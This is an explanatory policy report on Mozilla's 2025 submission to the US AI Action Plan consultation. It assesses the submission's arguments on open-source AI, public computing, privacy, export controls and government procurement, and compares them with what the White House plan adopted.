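# Mozilla's 2025 submission to the US AI Action Plan consultation

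## What was the AI Action Plan consultation, and why did Mozilla take part?

America's AI Action Plan is the Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), published in July 2025. Before finishing it, the administration asked the public what it should contain, through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox web browser, was one of thousands to respond. In its March 2025 submission, Mozilla asked for support for open-source AI and public computing power, among other things. It had been making that case in Washington for about a year, mostly to the Biden administration, which had quite different ideas about AI from the Trump administration.

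### A new policy and a call for comments

The earlier policy rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes Biden's order as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements for AI systems. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The text of the later order in the Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already refers to Biden's order as "revoked", though people often credit the later order with the revocation, as AI Law Wiki does.

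In Executive Order 14179, Trump set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He ordered three officials (the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The same three officials had 180 days to write an action plan for achieving the policy.

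The call for comments followed on 6 February as a request for information (RFI), a formal notice in which a US agency invites public comment without proposing a rule. An RFI gives respondents very little leverage. When an agency proposes a rule, it has to address the significant objections it receives, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't. After an RFI, the agency can ignore the comments. The notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the National Science Foundation published on OSTP's behalf, promised only to consider the comments.

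Respondents had until 15 March to submit up to 15 pages. Many of the suggested topics were familiar to Mozilla, including open-source development, competition, data privacy, energy consumption, procurement, education and workforce. The list also covered chips, data centres, national defence, intellectual property and export controls, and respondents could add anything else they thought relevant. OSTP wanted actions that would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off private companies. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), OSTP's Lynne Parker called the plan a first step in securing that dominance. Respondents could still ask for more regulation, but the people reading their submissions had been instructed to look for ways to reduce it.

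Mozilla called for strong federal legislation in its submission, which was public by 14 March 2025, a day before the deadline (MLex, *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment*, 2025).

OSTP published the comments on 24 April, according to Mondaq (2025). NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected them. Its archive holds 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Business Roundtable among the respondents, along with several think tanks and civil society groups. There were so many comments that IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations for a searchable database.

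The notice required every respondent to agree that the government could reuse the contents of their submission "without attribution", which makes Mozilla's influence harder to judge. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, says the plan incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 comments but does not identify whose. Where the plan agrees with Mozilla's submission, the agreement alone cannot show that Mozilla influenced the plan, because many other respondents wanted some of the same things and officials may have wanted them already.

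### Why a browser maker has an AI policy

Mozilla started in 1998 as a community project to write open-source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share. Today the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit charity in California, wholly owns the Mozilla Corporation, which it set up in August 2005. The corporation develops Firefox and pays tax like any other business. Its income includes advertising and royalties from search partners, the firms whose search engines Firefox offers its users.

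Mozilla's interest in AI comes from its own history. It built Firefox to break a monopoly in browsers, and in a 2024 post, *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, it reported seeing "similar patterns of concentration" in AI. In *A Vision for AI and Data*, Bdeir writes that the largest technology companies develop their models behind closed doors, so outsiders often cannot audit them and cannot afford to build their own. Mozilla gave the same reason for responding to OSTP in the summary of its submission, posted on 24 March 2025. It wrote that a handful of companies were in a position to control the major AI systems, and that this threatened competition and innovation.

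The comparison with browsers is limited because volunteers with ordinary computers could contribute to a browser, whereas training a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of computing power. Bdeir partly concedes this, recalling that in Mozilla's early days it felt as if you could "just hack your way" to a different relationship with technology. The difference helps to explain why Mozilla's AI policy has always covered more than the freedom to publish code, and also calls for public spending.

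Mozilla also has a financial interest in the outcome. In its response to a Department of Energy consultation, Mozilla (2024) reported that the foundation was devoting its whole budget of $30 million a year to work on trustworthy AI. Mozilla was also putting $30 million into Mozilla.ai, its AI research and development company, and $35 million into startups, some of which work on AI. Government support for open-source AI would probably help those investments. This is a reason to check Mozilla's arguments, as one would check those of Google or OpenAI, but not to dismiss them.

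### What Mozilla had argued before

Mozilla's first big intervention of 2024 concerned open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that make up most of a language model, and training adjusts them until the model gives useful output. Early that year, the Commerce Department was consulting on whether open-weight models were too dangerous to leave unrestricted, since developers cannot take the weights back after publishing them.

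Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a letter to the commerce secretary with nearly 50 signatories. They argued that the government should look at marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models. They also argued that rules should generally target harmful uses of AI rather than the publication of models. Mozilla then submitted its own comments on 27 March.

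The result was about as good as Mozilla could have hoped for. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, recommended no restrictions for the time being, though it wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. It also said that open weights alone would not produce lasting competition, a point Mozilla repeated in its post on the report. But NTIA had run the consultation under Biden's executive order. Trump's order, as worded, therefore put its recommendation up for review in early 2025, which gave Mozilla a fairly direct reason to make its case again.

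Open-source AI is AI that people are free to use, study, change and share, which requires more than open weights. Someone with only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot find out much about how its developer made it. Stricter definitions therefore also require, for example, the training code and information about the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024, and Mozilla endorsed it as an important step. But the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, told OSTP in its own response that it was still "premature" to adopt a formal definition.

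On 30 September 2024 Mozilla published a paper on Public AI, its term for AI resources built as public goods, for public purposes and public use. The launch post, Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), compares this to public buses on the same roads as private cars, or a postal service alongside private couriers. Public AI overlaps with open-source AI, but it is defined by whom the work serves, whereas a company may release an open model for purely commercial reasons. It covers data, computing and skilled people as well as models, and Mozilla includes work from outside the state, such as non-profit labs and its own collection of voice recordings. By Mozilla's figures, non-profit labs had put nearly $1 billion into open-source AI, while hundreds of billions were going into private AI. Mozilla said this left uses such as matching cancer patients to clinical trials and detecting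 illegal mining short of resources.

Mozilla's November 2024 response to the Department of Energy applied all this to one programme, a proposed initiative on AI for science and security. Mozilla wanted the department to publish its models and datasets by default, buy hardware from startups where it could, and release figures on AI's energy and water use. It proposed that the models meet at least the Open Source Initiative's definition, and ideally that the training data be released as well. It also praised recent White House guidance on promoting competition when agencies buy AI. Two months later, Trump ordered the budget office to revise that guidance and one other memorandum.

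Mozilla repeated several of these requests, and part of its reasoning, in its submission to OSTP. It had told the Department of Energy during the Biden administration that cheap American open-source models would spread American technical standards and commercial ties abroad, so its appeals to national leadership in March 2025 were not simply tailored to the new administration.

### What weights and public computing are good for

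The Department of Energy response also mentions the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Congress ordered a study of the idea in a 2020 law, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in 2024. Researchers often need both public computing of this kind and open weights, because they serve different purposes.

Suppose a medical school wants to find out why a language model misreads certain clinical notes. If the weights are open, its researchers can run the model on machines that the university controls, so the patients' records stay where they are. They can record what happens in each layer of the model as it processes a note. They can switch off one component and see whether the mistake goes away, or retrain the model on corrected notes. Then they can publish the altered weights so another lab can repeat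 the experiment on the same model.

Researchers who use a company's paid service normally send in text and get text back. Some companies let customers retrain a model, but those companies set the terms and don't share the weights. A company can also change or withdraw the model partway through a study.

Running or retraining a model takes far more hardware than downloading its weights. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, more than an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold. Retraining all of it by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the computer has to store how each number is changing as well as the number itself. That is roughly 1,100 gigabytes, or fourteen such chips, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. Few university departments have that much hardware, and NAIRR exists to fill this sort of gap.

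*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) goes further and describes weights on their own as "inert", useful only to a small elite with the money, computing power and engineers to deploy them. This is about right for the largest models but too strong for small ones, many of which run on a laptop. Mozilla itself gives away llamafile, a tool for running models locally.

### The plan that followed

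The White House released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 23-page plan was written by the holders of the three posts Trump had named in January. They were Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser.

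The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists the plan's three pillars as accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. The first pillar includes a section on open-source and open-weight AI. The White House (2025) announced more than 90 federal policy actions across the three pillars, which it said the administration "will take in the coming weeks and months".

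The plan itself lists them under a more modest heading, "Recommended Policy Actions", in the copy held by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan is not a law, and it does not by itself bind agencies or provide money. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, contrasts it with three executive orders that the White House released alongside it, which do bind federal agencies within the limits of the president's powers. Those orders cover the political neutrality of AI that the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. Everything else in the plan depends on agencies using the powers and budgets they already have, on further orders from the president, or on Congress.

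## What did Mozilla ask the government to do, and how sound were its reasons?

Mozilla grouped its requests under five headings in the summary of its submission, which Joel Burke and Jenn Taylor Hodges wrote. It was fairly clear about what it wanted, but it named very few agencies and proposed no budgets or deadlines.

| Heading | Request | Agency or instrument named | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
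| Openness, competition and accountability | Policies that encourage open-source development, prevent monopoly and reduce AI's risks | None | Users and developers have little insight into closed models, or control over them |
| Public AI infrastructure | Public investment in computing and other resources, and more use of open-source models by federal, state and local governments | NAIRR | Wider access to AI, savings for taxpayers and less dependence on single suppliers |
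| Open-source AI | No general restrictions on models, and measures aimed at particular harms instead | Export controls, as something to avoid | More of the world's products would rest on American AI |
| Energy | Collecting and sharing data on AI's energy use, together with industry | None | Better planning of infrastructure, so that AI does not strain the grid or raise costs |
| Talent | Investment in community colleges, public universities, apprenticeships and retraining | Partnerships like the one between Dakota State University and Army Cyber | American competitiveness |

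Mozilla was blunter about regulation in the submission itself than in its summary. MLex quotes Mozilla telling OSTP that "well-designed regulation is needed to make AI more trustworthy". In the summary, Mozilla wrote of "effective governance" and did not use the word "regulation". Accountability is therefore the vaguest of the requests. Someone who read only the summary could not tell whether Mozilla wanted a law, a regulator or a voluntary standard.

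Mozilla's recommendation that governments use open-source models themselves was the easiest for officials to act on. It probably needs no new law, and the federal government already buys billions of dollars of software a year. Mozilla noted this spending in its Policy Vision, a wider set of priorities for 2025 and 2026 that it published three days after the summary. According to the Open Source Initiative, IFP highlighted the recommendation in its database of responses.

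One of Mozilla's reasons was vendor lock-in, which is dependence on one supplier because switching to another costs too much. If an agency builds a benefits helpline on one company's model, it writes its instructions, tests and security paperwork around that model. If the company then doubles the price or retires the model, the agency has to redo much of that work. An agency using an open-weight model can move it to another host or to its own machines. The agency can still become dependent on a host's other software, so open weights only partly protect against lock-in.

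Mozilla asked the government to "work with the industry" on energy, which suggests cooperation rather than compulsion. Mozilla had gone further in its 2024 response to the Department of Energy, proposing that the department require companies selling it computing power to publish their energy and resource use. It wanted standardised figures for the whole life of an AI system, from making the chips to running the finished model. In Mozilla's experience of funding research in this area, the lack of such data was one of the main obstacles.

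Mozilla's reason for wanting the figures also changed. In 2024 it mostly wanted them to help developers build and choose more efficient models, whereas in the summary it wanted them for planning infrastructure. Developers need to know how much electricity a model uses per task, while grid operators need to know how much power a particular data centre will draw, where, and from what year. Mozilla did not specify which data it wanted, and figures for individual models would not help a grid operator much.

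The training request was the least controversial and the least developed. Mozilla did not estimate how many workers the country lacked or which skills they needed. Its 2024 response was more specific about where to find workers, suggesting working with unions and holding events in places that used to depend on coal, metallurgy and mining.

### Privacy

The summary has no heading for privacy, although OSTP had listed it among its suggested topics. Mozilla set out its position on privacy in the Policy Vision, and had explained most of its reasoning in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee the year before.

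In the Policy Vision, Mozilla asked Congress for a comprehensive federal privacy law that would include protections specific to AI and uphold data minimisation, the principle of collecting only the data that a specific purpose requires. It also wanted more money and powers for privacy regulators, particularly to pursue data brokers, companies that trade in personal data.

The argument for a law is about competition as much as rights. Tiwari (2024), in *Written Testimony of Udbhav Tiwari*, told the senators that AI had turned any extra data into a possible advantage, so companies would collect as much as they could to build "data moats" against rivals. Tiwari, then Mozilla's director of global product policy, called this a race to the bottom. A law that binds everyone would remove the disadvantage a company faces when it alone collects less. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because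 limits on new collection could also protect the companies that already hold the most data, unless the law covers their existing stores too.

Mozilla also wanted support for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people use data while limiting what it reveals about individuals. The Policy Vision requests research funding through the National Science Foundation and NIST, the federal standards institute. The simplest technique is to process data on the user's own device. Firefox translates web pages this way, so the text never reaches Mozilla. Another technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to results so that nobody can confidently tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. More noise gives better protection but less accurate results.

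Tiwari presented openness as good for privacy, since people can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and outsiders can check how it works. The two can conflict, though. Tiwari warned that models may reveal private information from their training data, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model found to do this. Mozilla had also told the Department of Energy that developers should ideally release training data. That is reasonable for the scientific data it was discussing, but hard to reconcile with data minimisation when the data are personal.

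### Is open-source AI cheaper?

The summary's only statistic is that 60% of decision-makers reported lower implementation costs with open-source AI than with proprietary tools. It comes from a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and Mozilla disclosed its involvement. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, the preview article that Mozilla cited, gives the sample as more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries.

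The survey measured opinions, and the 60% figure is the share of decision-makers who reported a saving of any size. Many of them presumably chose open-source tools because they expected to save money, and organisations with different needs might not have the same experience. Fewer respondents (46%) reported lower maintenance costs, according to *Open source technology in the age of AI*, McKinsey's page for the full report.

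Mozilla left out the findings that favour proprietary tools. In the full report, 48% of respondents saw useful results sooner from proprietary AI. Security and compliance were cited as a main barrier to adopting open-source AI by 56%, and uncertainty about long-term support by 45%. Among leaders who preferred proprietary tools, 72% gave security, risk and control as a top reason.

These worries matter because Mozilla also claimed that open-source AI "improves security". It explained in 2024 that many people can examine open code and models for flaws. This works for ordinary software because programmers can read the code. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so outside researchers mostly have to test how a model behaves. They can test it much more thoroughly when they have the weights, but "improves security" is still too strong as a general claim. The survey does not refute the claim,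 because respondents reported concerns rather than break-ins.

Mozilla's later figures are mixed too. In its first *State of Open Source AI* report, announced in July 2026, Mozilla (2026) said that costs had fallen up to 50-fold in three years. The research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers for the report and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of open-model users had put them into production (in real products or services), compared with 63% for closed models.

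The gap depends on organisation size. At small businesses the production rates were almost equal. At large enterprises the rate for closed models rose to 73%, while the rate for open models never exceeded 57%. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero told Mozilla that the problem was not purely model quality, and blamed missing infrastructure. Quality still matters for harder work. Carey (2026) reports in *Mozilla Report* that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of AI agents working through a computer's command line, while the best open model in the report scored 67.9%.

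The evidence supports the claim that many organisations find open models cheaper to set up, but it only weakly supports Mozilla's promise of savings for taxpayers. The survey was about businesses, and a federal department probably has more in common with a large enterprise than with a startup. A small town without engineers might have to pay someone to run a free model.

### Should export controls cover open models?

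Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists and classifies the controlled items. A model's weights are a file, so copying them to a server in another country can count as an export. The developer of a closed model can comply by guarding the file and applying for a licence before moving it. But publishing an open model's weights makes them available in every country at once, so a licence requirement would amount to a ban on publication.

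In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the AI diffusion rule, which created a new classification, 4E091, to control the weights of certain advanced closed models. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a guide by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that the rule did not control the weights of open models, which are freely available to the public.

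Open models even limited which closed models the controls covered. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than that of the most advanced open model. If the most advanced open model had taken 300 units of computing to train, a closed model that took 200 would need no licence, since there is little point in guarding it when anyone can download a model that took more. If someone then released an open model that took 500, the threshold would rise to 500.

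In March 2025 Mozilla was arguing against a restriction that did not yet exist, and in its summary it referred only to "discussions" about restricting open-source AI. In the Policy Vision it asked the administration to affirm the position of NTIA, which had advised in 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being. The request was a sensible precaution while Trump's officials were reviewing Biden-era policy. Many other respondents wanted tougher export controls, though they focused mainly on chips and enforcement, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). In May the government announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it, two days before companies were due to comply (Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*).

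Mozilla's alternative was "more targeted and precise interventions for AI harms". It gave no examples in the summary, but its reasoning was presumably that the same model can summarise medical records and write fraudulent emails. Restricting the weights obstructs both uses, whereas a law against fraud applies only to the emails. Tiwari had also argued to the Senate that restrictive licensing could stifle competition, particularly from small companies and open-source developers.

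Targeting harms is difficult because someone has to catch the people causing them. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and close the account. It cannot monitor or cut off someone running an open model on a private machine, who can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A law against fraud may not help much either if that person is a criminal in another country.

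Mozilla's reply to this objection was the marginal-risk argument in its 2024 letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The centre's Kevin Bankston said at the time that the benefits of open models over closed ones were "rather clear, while the risks compared to closed models aren't" (Mozilla). Unclear risks may still be large, but a criminal who could not get an open model might manage with a closed one by disguising the requests or using someone else's account. American export controls also cannot restrict weights that Chinese companies publish, such as those of DeepSeek-R1.

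This is a good argument against export controls on models no more capable than those already published abroad, but a weaker one for leaving open models unrestricted permanently, because a future model might enable serious attacks that its users could not otherwise carry out. This is why NTIA wanted the government to keep monitoring the risks. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which favours openness, also recommends that the government build its capacity to monitor and mitigate them. Mozilla itself called the rapid spread of open-source technology "a double edged sword" in 2024, but it left this caveat out of the summary and did not ask for monitoring.

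### Would open models weaken the largest companies?

Training a leading model costs so much that often only the biggest technology companies can compete, as Tech Brew (2024) noted in its coverage of Mozilla's Public AI paper. Open weights let everyone else skip most of that cost. If the licence allows it, a startup can retrain a published model on building regulations and sell the result to architects. Several hosting companies can also offer the same model, so they have to compete on price and service.

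This seems to have happened to some extent. According to Mozilla's 2026 figures, open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Price competition would partly explain the low revenue, but it also means that developers who pay for training get little back, and some may stop publishing. Brookings describes a "familiar pattern" from the early internet, in which companies championed openness while they grew into major platforms and then turned to control.

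Many of the publishers are also the companies that Mozilla worries about. McKinsey found that in January 2025, the open-source AI tools businesses used most came from large technology companies such as Meta and Google. To run the models, customers often rent computers from a large cloud company, which gets paid whether the model is open or closed. Free models may even bring it more business. Mozilla wrote in a 2023 Fortune essay that established companies were using AI to consolidate their control over cloud computing, and had supplied the computing power and much of the funding for most of the new models. AI Now Institute's *The Openness Imperative* (2024), a chapter on public AI, similarly warns that openness could give a "fake veneer of positivity" to further consolidation.

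Mozilla's best answer is that it asked for public computing as well as open models. NAIRR could help a university or a small business study and adapt models, but it would have to be far larger to give companies an alternative to the commercial cloud. Public spending can also strengthen the dominant firms if agencies rent the computing from them. Mozilla raised this risk in 2024, when it urged the Department of Energy to consider whether the department's purchases might support companies behaving anti-competitively. By June 2026, Surman was counting control of AI's infrastructure among "the questions that matter most" (*Mozilla President*, 2026).

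Antitrust law could address that control more directly. In the summary, Mozilla called for "preventing monopolistic control" but did not mention antitrust legislation. It discussed such legislation in the Policy Vision, where it asked Congress to act against practices such as harmful self-preferencing, in which a company that runs a platform favours its own products. It also wanted Congress to give regulators enough money, expertise and authority to enforce the law.

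Mozilla has a conflict of interest here because Google is, according to RTTNews, its biggest source of revenue. Google pays browser developers for search traffic. In March 2025, the same month as the submission, the Justice Department proposed barring all such payments as a remedy in its case against Google's search monopoly. Mozilla opposed the ban, arguing that it would greatly damage browser competition while doing little for search competition.

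Mozilla argued that cutting off Google's payments to independent browsers would barely affect Google's dominance, because the judge had found that these browsers accounted for just 1.15% of US search queries. Apple could manage without the money because it also sells devices, but Mozilla said it could not, and might have to give up Gecko, its browser engine, which turns a website's code into the page on the screen. Only three major engines remain, and the other two belong to Google and Apple. Since Apple's runs almost entirely on Apple's own devices, losing Gecko would leave Google's as the only major engine that works across different makers' devices.

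This argument is self-interested but fairly good, and its key number comes from the judge. It justifies exempting small browsers, but not leaving Google free to pay everyone, and Mozilla's objection was mostly about the small browsers. Google's payments do not obviously explain Mozilla's requests on AI, since Mozilla also asked for tougher antitrust law, which would probably hurt Google.

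## What did the Action Plan do about open models and public computing?

The Action Plan has a section of about a page on open models, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The White House endorsed them more warmly than Mozilla could have counted on, given how worried the administration was about China. But most of the section's five recommended actions concern access to computing power. None would fund an open model or require a federal agency to use one.

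### The reasons for supporting open models

The White House gave three practical reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed-model vendor. Businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data that they cannot send to a vendor. Academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. Mozilla had made versions of all three arguments, though in its summary it applied the point about dependence to governments.

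The research argument supports fully open models better than open-weight ones, whose developers often withhold the training data. The White House described both kinds as models that anyone can download and modify. The Open Source Initiative's submission, *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025), had recommended the initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI, which covers training code and data as well as weights. The White House adopted no definition, so a company that publishes only weights can claim the same support as a lab that publishes everything.

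The White House also argued that open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Mozilla made nearly the same argument, that open-source AI would put American technology inside more of the world's products. If a hospital software firm in Brazil builds on an American open model, its engineers learn the tools that go with it, and the next American version becomes the easiest upgrade. But the US government cannot take back a model the firm has already downloaded, so openness brings influence over standards without much leverage over the firms that use the models.

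The same reasoning applies to China. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit lab Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that startups building on open models mostly used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The White House wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values". By December 2026 the best open-weight models were still Chinese.

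The White House added that whether to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Lambert took this to mean that the government would mostly not interfere. That suits developers who want to publish their models, as Mozilla wanted. It also means that officials will not press companies with closed models to open them, and Lambert concluded that someone would have to invest in organisations that have no commercial reason to keep their models closed.

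### The five actions

The White House recommended that agencies:

1. help to create a financial market for computing power;
2. work with leading technology companies to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot;
3. build a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR;
4. publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development;
5. bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

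NITRD had already collected public comments on the research strategy between 29 April and 29 May 2025, two months before the Action Plan came out. The strategy will guide federal research for three to five years, but the White House's instruction does not require it to favour open models.

Only the last action deals with open models directly. The White House gave the job to NTIA, which had run the Biden administration's consultation on open weights, as the Open Source Initiative pointed out in *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Lambert welcomed the idea because American companies publish few open models, partly for lack of business value, and more users might change that. But the White House set no date or budget for the meetings. They may also be aimed at the wrong businesses, since large enterprises were the ones that lagged in using open models in SlashData's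 later survey.

| Mozilla's request | In the plan | Missing from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage open-source AI | A "supportive environment" for open models, and meetings to promote them to smaller businesses | Money for building open models, and a definition of open source |
| Avoid general restrictions on models | Developers decide whether to release, and new export controls concern chips and chipmaking equipment | A commitment not to restrict open weights later |
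| Invest in public computing, including NAIRR | A market for computing power, more company contributions and a lean NAIRR | A budget, and new publicly owned capacity for NAIRR |
| Use open-source models in federal, state and local government | A remark that open models help governments adopt AI | Any instruction or preference |

### A market for computing power

Someone who wants a thousand AI chips often has to rent them for two or three years to get a low price, according to Lambert. The White House said such contracts put large-scale computing beyond the budgets of most academics and many startups. It wants a market for computing like those for commodities, with spot contracts, in which the buyer pays today's price for immediate delivery, and forward contracts, in which the buyer and seller agree a price today for later delivery.

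Suppose a university lab needs 100 chips for 30 days next March, or 72,000 chip-hours. A two-year contract at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $3.5 million, almost all of it for time the lab would not use. A forward contract at $2.50 would cost $180,000, and the lab would know that cost when it applied for its grant. Buying on the spot market in March would cost $288,000 if the price were $4, or $108,000 if it were $1.50. The forward contract makes the cost certain, but not necessarily lower. A startup stuck with a two-year contract could also use the market to sell the lab a month the startup did not need.

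Computing power is harder to trade than a uniform commodity such as graded wheat, because the value of a chip-hour depends on the type of chip, its memory and how fast it can exchange data with nearby chips. This may be why the White House wanted NIST, the federal standards institute, to help.

In a market of this kind, the lab in the example still has to find $180,000, whereas a publicly funded computing centre can give researchers free time on the merits of their proposals. A market does not add any chips by itself. If demand jumps, the price rises, and universities will probably be among the first to drop out. The chips would still belong to the cloud companies whose control worried Mozilla.

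Publicly owned machines have drawbacks too. The government has to choose them years ahead, they age quickly, and researchers may have to queue. A market could usefully fill the gaps, but Mozilla instead asked for "investments in the tools and resources necessary to build Public AI infrastructure", in a passage of the submission quoted by MLex.

### A lean NAIRR

NAIRR comes closest to that request. Its pilot combines federal computers with in-kind contributions from companies and non-profits, such as computing time, models and licensed software. Mozilla did not object to that mixture. It had used the pilot as an example of a public option in its 2024 paper on Public AI, Tech Brew reported.

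Six weeks after the plan, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, showed what "lean" meant. Its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operations centre for up to $35 million over up to five years. The centre would run a single web portal, coordinate the contributors and support users. It could not use the money to buy or operate the computers researchers use for their work, or to hold competitions to fund such computers.

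NSF gave the award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced it on 1 September 2026 and reported that the NAIRR pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. A year earlier, NSF had put the figure at just over 400, in 48 states. NAIRR now also has an organisation meant to outlast the pilot.

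The budget, however, is only $7 million a year. Even if the centre could spend all of it on renting chips at $2.50 per chip-hour, it could run only about 320 around the clock. In January 2023, the federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, including around $60 million a year for the organisation running it. The comparison is not exact, because NSF separately supports the teams that run the pilot, but it suggests that the government chose a much smaller programme than the task force had in mind.

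Relying on contributions lets researchers use current commercial hardware and models without waiting for the government to build anything, and it costs taxpayers less. But the companies decide what to offer and for how long. A company may contribute credits for a closed model, which do not let researchers inspect the weights. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a company whose computers they depend on.

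Another limit, which Lambert pointed out, is that NAIRR gives small amounts of computing to many people. This is crucial for research but does not produce a strong open model, because training one takes a great deal of computing in one place. NAIRR also does little for small businesses, which Mozilla had listed among its beneficiaries. NSF describes NAIRR's users as researchers and educators.

Other federal money partly fills these gaps. In August 2025, NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, including $75 million from NSF. This is the clearest case of federal money for open models since the plan, though NSF had probably been considering the project for some time before it.

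In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme for regional AI computing hubs, in partnership with state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. NSF is also paying for a large new supercomputing facility in Texas, which it envisions as a key part of a future NAIRR. It committed $457 million to that project in 2024, under Biden, so the biggest public investment of this sort predates the Action Plan.

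### Government use of open models

The White House recognised that open models help governments with sensitive data, but its plan does not mention encouraging the federal government to use open-source AI, as FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out. The White House instead proposed a procurement "toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models and customise them. It also wanted agencies to give "frontier language models" to every employee whose work could benefit. An open model could qualify for the toolbox, but the most capable models are closed, so the second proposal probably favours closed vendors.

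Mozilla had wanted more than this for years. Its president, Mark Surman, told FedScoop in 2023 that requiring open source in procurement would make federal spending benefit the public and the industry, and that the government would not have to "pay twice for stuff". Whitney McNamara of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, defended the omission, telling FedScoop that proprietary software is appropriate in plenty of cases and that the plan was not the place to be too prescriptive. That is a fair objection to a mandate, but Mozilla's summary asked only that governments increasingly adopt open models, which the White House could have encouraged without requiring.

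The rules that agencies follow help open models more than the plan does. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda to replace Biden-era guidance. In M-25-21, on using AI, OMB told agencies to share with one another the AI code they had developed, including models. This saves an agency from paying for something another agency already has, but does not affect whether it chooses an open model from outside government.

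OMB told agencies in M-25-22, its memorandum on buying AI, to guard against vendor lock-in through contract terms on knowledge transfer, clear pricing and licensing, and moving data and models to another supplier. A closed vendor can partly meet these terms, for example by returning the agency's data in a usable format, but will rarely hand over the model. The memorandum therefore gives open models an advantage without naming them as the preferred choice. Mozilla cannot take credit for either memorandum, since Trump had ordered the revisions in January.

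Vendors' discounts have since weakened Mozilla's argument about cost. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies its ChatGPT Enterprise service for $1 per agency for a year. An agency would pay more than that for the computers to run an open model. But an offer like this is also how lock-in starts, because staff get used to the product before the agency has to pay full price. The following month the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced that agencies could also use Meta's open-weight Llama models.

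### Restrictions on open models

The tougher export controls the White House proposed were on hardware. It wanted officials to explore using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern", and watch for chips diverted through third countries. It also wanted new controls on components of chipmaking machines. American models appear in this part of the plan mainly as something to sell abroad, in packages with chips and software.

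Mozilla therefore got what it wanted on export controls, at least for now. But the White House did not promise to leave open weights unrestricted. It called for "strong export controls on sensitive technologies", which a later official could interpret broadly enough to cover weights. In the Policy Vision, Mozilla had asked the White House to repeat NTIA's 2024 advice against restricting open weights, but it did not.

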